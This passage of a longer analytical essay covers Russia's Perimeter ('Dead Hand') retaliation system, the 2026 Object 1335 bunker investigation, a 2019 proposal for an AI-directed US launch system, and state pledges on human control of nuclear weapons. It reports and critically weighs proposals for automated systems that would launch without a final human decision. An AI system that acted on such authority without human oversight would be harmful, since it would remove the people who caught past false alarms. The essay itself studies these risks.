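Soviet planners began work on Perimeter in the 1970s and put it into service in January 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control, and from Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, describes the sequence its designers intended.

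The leadership had to put the system into combat mode, which it would do once it had detected a missile attack. Sensors would then start looking for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a Romanian news report, lists seismic vibrations and radiation among the signs. A 2009 article in Wired, for which Yarynich was a main source, also lists air pressure. If the sensors found an explosion, the system checked whether it could still reach the political leaders and the General Staff. As long as it could, the decision to launch stayed with them.

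If the links were dead, authority passed to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could do nothing or launch command rockets, which carried radio equipment instead of warheads and would broadcast coded launch orders in flight to every surviving missile. The United States kept similar rockets until 1991, so Perimeter was unusual in how it transferred authority to the bunker.

The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair made Perimeter publicly known in the West. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a day in November 1984 when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The launches were an exercise of Perimeter, though they looked like an ordinary test. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically if the top commanders were dead. Yarynich, his source, later clarified that the missiles would obey the command rockets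 automatically, but that people in the bunker had to decide to launch those rockets. After that, the system did not need the crews who would normally turn the keys, so the officers in the bunker were the last people who could prevent a mistaken launch.

None of the famous false alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions, because none involved an explosion. A system that requires explosions is much less prone to false alarms than one that launches on a radar track, although it cannot launch before the enemy's missiles land. But Perimeter's conditions are less independent than they look. A single terrorist nuclear bomb in Moscow could shake the ground, release radiation and cut the link to the leadership at once. If the leadership had already switched the system on during a crisis, only an officer could question why there had been one explosion and not hundreds.

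### Why it stopped short

Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill them and destroy their command posts before they could order retaliation. In journalists' findings summarised by Khodorkovsky, Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear specialist at Stanford, says the Soviet state was so hierarchical that its leaders expected everything beneath them to collapse without them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, Soviet leaders also believed that Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war.

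Perimeter was also meant to reduce the pressure to launch quickly. A leader with only minutes to respond to a warning may launch because he fears he will soon be unable to. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because officers could still retaliate if the warning proved true. For a government that might otherwise have launched on a warning like the one Petrov received, this could well have been a net gain in safety. Many of the accounts of this purpose come from people who worked on the system and had reason to present it favorably, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their testimony.

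The designers also considered removing the officers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* describes the rejected version, relying on Podvig's work. After the leadership had activated the system, the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. A broken cable that blocked the order could therefore have caused a launch even if the leaders were alive. The planners abandoned the idea because they might not have been able to stop the process.

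Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, still supported the idea. In a 1985 memorandum he complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. The leaders would have switched the system on when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially notified the adversary. This is the closest historical parallel to Putin's announcement in the Estonian scenario, though the Soviet system would have responded to a nuclear attack and Putin's would strike first. Belyakov understood that warning the enemy was part of the system's purpose. His colleagues do not seem to have been interested, and the system was never built.

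The planners' worry about an unstoppable process is good evidence that fear of losing control shaped the design. Belyakov's complaint is weaker evidence, because officials ignore proposals for many reasons, including cost and other departments' jealousy.

An incident that Podvig recalls from the 1970s suggests that the planners would have lost a safeguard against false orders by automating launch. The central command post mistakenly sent out a preliminary instruction to prepare missiles for launch, and only one command post followed the procedure as written. Most commanders suspected that something was wrong, and even officers low in the chain knew enough to hesitate. The incident must also have alarmed anyone who wanted retaliation to be certain, because commanders might doubt a real order too.

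### From state secret to taunt

Perimeter could not frighten an enemy while it was secret. Keeping it secret makes sense if Soviet leaders wanted insurance, and perhaps some peace of mind, more than leverage. Secrecy would also have kept the Americans from looking for ways to disable the command rockets.

Russian officials have since spoken more openly. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said it had even improved. SB News' *Insurance against apocalypse*, a Belarusian newspaper article, reports both statements. Adevărul's *Sub un munte din Urali, Putin și-a construit ultima linie de apărare* reports that in 2020 Putin told senior officers that an "absolutely secure" centre for controlling the strategic nuclear forces was nearly complete.

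In the summer of 2025, after Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine, he and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chair of the country's Security Council, began trading insults online. On 31 July Medvedev invoked the system, telling Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*, an article on the British entertainment site LADbible, treats this as a hint at nuclear war. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions". He did not make clear whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered.

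The Kremlin's spokesman played the matter down a few days later, pointing out that American submarines are always on duty. Trump's deadline passed without the sweeping sanctions he had threatened, and he met Putin in Alaska on 15 August. There is no evidence linking this outcome to Medvedev's remark, and Trump had moved his deadlines before, though a believer in nuclear coercion could call it a concession.

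The episode is a weak test of automated threats. Medvedev did not say what would trigger a launch or claim that anyone had switched the system on, and he does not command Russia's nuclear forces. His remark was closer to the vague warning in the British surveys than to the automated threat. Trump immediately responded with a show of force, which at least fits the finding that nuclear talk hardens people's feelings towards Russia.

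### The bunker under the mountain

On 26 September 2026 the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation into Object 1335, a Russian command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled businessman and long-standing opponent of Putin, founded and funds the Dossier Center, and he described Perimeter's workings in his newsletter the day after the investigation appeared. His interest in the story is not neutral, but the main evidence does not depend on him. Danwatch's reporters collected more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military procurement, according to its article *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026).

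The documents leave little doubt that Russia has greatly enlarged the bunker. Between 2018 and 2024 the defence ministry placed thousands of orders for it. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (*Медіа*, 2026), these included at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, more than 56,500 tonnes of cement, 21 electrical substations and about 600 kilometres of cable. The documents refer to at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. Satellite images also show new entrances.

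Purchases of concrete and cable do not show who decides to launch. In 2019 the ministry bought cooling equipment with a capacity of about five megawatts, which the journalists think might serve communications and computing equipment that runs around the clock. They may be right, but a rule such as Perimeter's would run on a laptop, so the size of the cooling plant does not indicate whether the software needs an officer's permission.

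Both Russian officers and outside experts have linked the bunker to Perimeter. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental duty. In 2025 Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on full combat duty two years earlier. The link looks fairly well supported, since both officers' accounts and the extensive building work are consistent with it.

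Khalin is the only source for the most alarming claim, that Russia's leaders now have the technical means to retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In Russian military usage, a person still makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, retaliation can go ahead without a further human decision once the leadership has activated the system and its conditions are met. If Khalin is right, Russia has the fully automated launch system that Belyakov wanted in 1985.

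Khalin is well placed to know, because he helped develop the original Perimeter and returned to lead the work on a new control component. According to *"Мертвая рука" Путина*, from the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN, a secret decree ordered the component in 2005 and it passed its tests by 2010. But Khalin was writing about his own life's work in a newspaper for missile veterans, and he had stopped working on the modernisation more than a decade before the bunker went on duty. He also described a technical capability, and a leadership can have an automatic mode without ever intending to use it.

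Podvig rejects much of the story. He told The Insider that the facility was real but that "nothing was ever deactivated". In a 2006 post he wrote that Perimeter was only a communication system and that it "did not and does not have" an automatic response. He is surely right that "reactivated" is the wrong word, and Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the Wired article, also said that the system was never retired.

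Podvig and Khalin may contradict each other less than they appear to about the automatic mode, because Podvig made his statement in 2006, four years before the new component passed its tests. There is no documentary evidence of what the component can do. Khalin's claim still needs more support, since Soviet planners rejected this design and a single retired general's account is weak evidence that their successors changed their minds.

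The other experts the journalists consulted did not go as far as Khalin. Lewis said the simplest explanation was that Russia was probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation, and admitted this was a bold claim. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear programmes, thought it fitted Putin's fear of decapitation. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies at Norway's military staff college, saw the building work mainly as protection and pointed to the American bunker-busting bombs that had hit Iran. Those strikes came in 2025, after the orders in the documents, so they cannot explain why the work began, though Russia had known about the bombs for years.

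The Kremlin did not answer the journalists' questions, judging by Dima (2026), *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali*. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, repeated the findings and Lewis's comments in Есина (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*. SB News, writing from Russia's closest ally, called the Sunday Times article "clearly propagandistic" but agreed that Perimeter exists. In Pravda.Ru's *Confusão britânica sobre o Perimeter*, a Russian political scientist described the work as standard modernisation to preserve parity. The same article claimed, without giving a source, that Perimeter is a network of scattered nodes, each able to issue launch orders automatically if it loses contact with central command. This is more automation than the investigators had attributed to Russia.

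Russia may have wanted the West to find out. Some experts think the ministry published the tenders deliberately, according to the Czech report iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne*. But Danwatch says that the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database, and that its reporters needed servers in three countries to copy it. It seems at least as likely that Russia was careless with its secrets as that it was sending a signal. Either way, outsiders now have reason to wonder about an automatic mode that Russia's leaders have neither confirmed nor denied. This gives Putin some of the benefit of threatening automatic launch, though he has never done so.

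### An American dead hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand". They warned that hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles could arrive so quickly or with so little warning that the president might not have time to detect the attack, decide on a response and order it. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made beforehand.

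Lowther and McGiffin expected objections to their proposal and first considered other options. The United States could rely on forces that survive a first strike, but that would mean accepting the strike. It could improve its warning of an enemy's preparations and be ready to attack first, or it could station weapons closer to its enemies so that they had equally little time to respond. Lowther and McGiffin thought each option had serious drawbacks, and the last two would make a crisis more dangerous.

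The strongest objection to automation is that a computer does not improve the sensors. If radar fails to detect a stealthy missile, software reading that radar will miss it too. Automation saves only the minutes people spend judging a warning, and in past false alarms officers used those minutes to discover the mistake. It helps against an undetected strike only if the machine waits for explosions, as Perimeter does. By then the United States could retaliate from its submarines without a machine, provided someone with the authority to order it was still alive.

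Critics also objected that the program would have to be trained on imaginary attacks, a problem Horowitz raised with Field when Field reported on the proposal. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, was enthusiastic about military AI except in nuclear command and control. His view was probably typical of the officers Lowther and McGiffin needed to convince. American officials did not take up the proposal.

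States can address the narrower fear, that nobody would be left to give an order, without launch software. The American military keeps airborne command posts for this purpose. In Britain, every new prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, to be opened if the state appears to have been destroyed. According to SB News, the options the letters are believed to contain include retaliating, holding back and leaving the choice to the commander. A commander who opens one has days or weeks to confirm what has happened. The letters may be the cheapest way anyone has devised to keep retaliation possible after a government is destroyed, and an enemy cannot predict what they say.

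### Who is tempted

Horowitz (2026) offers a general explanation of such choices in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that, other things being equal, the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from speed and has no reason to accept the extra risk of an accident.

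Under the inequality used earlier for the wargame players, automation is worth having if d, the chance of an attack on the leadership, times s, the share of such attacks it would deter, exceeds the added risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose d is 1 percent. A state whose retaliation is in doubt might put s at 20 percent, so it would tolerate an added risk of up to one in 500. If a state already has submarines that everyone expects to survive, a machine would deter few enemies who were not deterred already. With s at 1 percent, the limit falls to one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how two governments that judge computers equally reliable could reach opposite decisions.

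North Korea fits the prediction well. Its arsenal is small, and its enemies have talked openly about killing its leader at the start of a war. Under a law it adopted in September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not describe a computer, and "automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire. But unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea announced the arrangement, which suggests that it wanted the arrangement to deter attacks.

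The Soviet case fits this argument less neatly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads on land and at sea, but it still worried that an attack could stop its leaders from ordering retaliation. Confidence in a second strike therefore depends on command links as well as surviving missiles. As Horowitz would expect, these worries led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, but it kept officers in the system. Fear of decapitation can evidently lead a state to automate some of the launch process but not all of it.

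Horowitz adds that the danger changes as a technology matures. In an early "hype" period, people think a system works better than it does, so they trust it too much and stop looking for its errors. Later they may trust it too little. The most dangerous case would be a government with a vulnerable arsenal during a hype period. He concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces, and that regime type could matter too. Even an autocrat who distrusts his officers may not want to give a machine the decision that makes him important.

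### What governments have promised

Most of the nuclear powers that Horowitz would expect to be confident have made promises about human control. He counts four: the United States, Britain, France and China. The wording of these promises varies more than summaries suggest.

| Date | Who | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI | Government policy |
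| July 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper for a UN treaty conference |
| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement after a meeting of Biden and Xi |
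| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that the president's decisions need positive human action to carry them out | Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, a statement of policy |
| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly | A call for human control and oversight of nuclear command and control systems that use AI | Non-binding resolution |

The Biden–Xi statement is the only one made jointly by two rivals, and it is among the narrowest. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it, so a president who approves whatever a warning program recommends would still comply. The July 2022 paper is broader, since it mentions both informing the decision and executing it.

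None of the texts clearly specifies when a human must decide. Putin could claim that his Estonian system respects human control because he chose the red line himself and personally switched the computer on. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would also have made all the decisions in advance. The joint paper's reference to executing decisions and Section 1638's requirement for human action make it harder to claim that this counts as human control. States could remove the ambiguity with a one-sentence promise that a person will decide after the warning arrives and before any weapon is launched.

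The promises are also easy to withdraw. A new president can replace a Nuclear Posture Review without asking Congress. Section 1638 is law, but it declares a policy and sets no penalty. In 2023 American legislators proposed a stronger bill that would have barred federal money for any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The United States included a nuclear clause in its first draft of a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, in February 2023, but the version that other states began endorsing that November left it out. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have now endorsed the declaration.

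The UN resolution passed with more than a hundred states in favour, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The United States has promised human control elsewhere, but a state may accept a principle in its own words and still refuse to let a large group of non-nuclear states define it. The nuclear powers seem to value their freedom to interpret the commitment almost as much as the commitment itself.

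Russia has made no equivalent promise. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited Russia and China to match the Western commitment, and China did so jointly with Biden that November. Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This is compatible with Perimeter and perhaps with Khalin's automatic mode, since the president would switch it on. The doctrine has also widened the circumstances for nuclear use. Since November 2024, according to TSN, these have included conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territory.

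Putin has at least spoken as if he understood the danger. According to SB News, he told the Valdai forum on 1 October 2026 that the 1983 false alarm could have ended very differently with artificial intelligence in Petrov's place. The remark commits him to nothing, and he made it five days after the investigation, when he had an obvious reason to sound responsible. It is still an odd remark from a leader who wanted NATO to believe that a computer controls his missiles.

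The promises are weaker evidence than they seem that elites fear losing control. Britain, France and the United States have submarines that could retaliate after any attack, so they have given up an option they hardly needed. China's statement is slightly stronger evidence, because its arsenal was for a long time much smaller and more exposed. The Soviet decision remains the best evidence, since it went against a strong motive and was not meant to please an audience.

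### What outsiders could do

A treaty against automated launch systems would be hard to verify because nobody can inspect launch software with confidence. It would still be useful against threats like Putin's, because a government that automates its launches to coerce others has to tell them, which would reveal that it had broken the treaty. Inspectors would be needed only for secret systems meant for retaliation. A treaty would do little about those, and a state frightened enough to build one would probably not sign.

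The diplomatic climate is poor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals has lapsed, and SB News blames the United States. Horowitz favours more modest steps, such as dialogue and an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 deal in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on how to behave near each other. Governments would share information about their AI-enabled systems, so that one side could explain a malfunctioning drone before the other took it for an attack. The agreement might prevent a stray aircraft near Estonia from triggering a military response, though it would not restrain a leader who wants to frighten people.

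Sanctions could discourage leaders from announcing such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz measured an effect of nine percentage points among MPs. If automation raised Putin's chance of getting his way by that much, a guaranteed penalty worth more than 9 percent of the prize would outweigh the gain. Such a penalty would be hard to find because Russia is already under very heavy sanctions, so new ones would have limited effect. Governments would also struggle to know when to lift a penalty if they could not tell whether the system was off. And a penalty would deter bluffers more than leaders who had really automated, so NATO might have more reason to believe anyone who made the claim anyway.

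Horowitz's argument suggests that it would help to let adversaries feel secure in their ability to retaliate, uncomfortable as that is. Weapons that can destroy a buried command post give Russian planners a reason to take people out of the launch process, and a bunker that can survive those weapons weakens that reason. If so, some of the steel and cement under the mountain may have made the world slightly safer, even if the builders did not intend this. American and British leaders could also say plainly that they do not plan to begin a war by killing Russia's leaders, though Russia might not believe them. None of this would dissuade a leader who wants an automated system for coercion, because he may be sure he can retaliate and still want to take Estonia.

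Making NATO's own forces more secure would also help. If the alliance could absorb a strike and respond later, it would not need to answer an automated system with one of its own, and its leaders would have more time to find out whether a launch was a mistake. The threat of retaliation can deter a person from turning on an automated system, though it has no effect on the system once it is running.

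That person should know in advance how NATO would treat a launch. The alliance could declare that it will hold a leader responsible for whatever his system fires, as if he had given the order himself. This would also remove part of the excuse that might have tempted British MPs to give way, because NATO would officially treat an automated threat as Putin's own. Planners could work out which NATO flights and exercises a badly designed trigger might wrongly register as an attack, and how to warn Russia about them without asking its permission.

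Negotiators should also settle the terms of any concession beforehand and insist on a shutdown of the automated system as part of the deal. Checking the shutdown would be nearly as hard as checking the original claim. However, Russia could return the launch decision to its officers and let NATO's intelligence agencies watch the orders go out. Negotiators should consider how that might work before a crisis.
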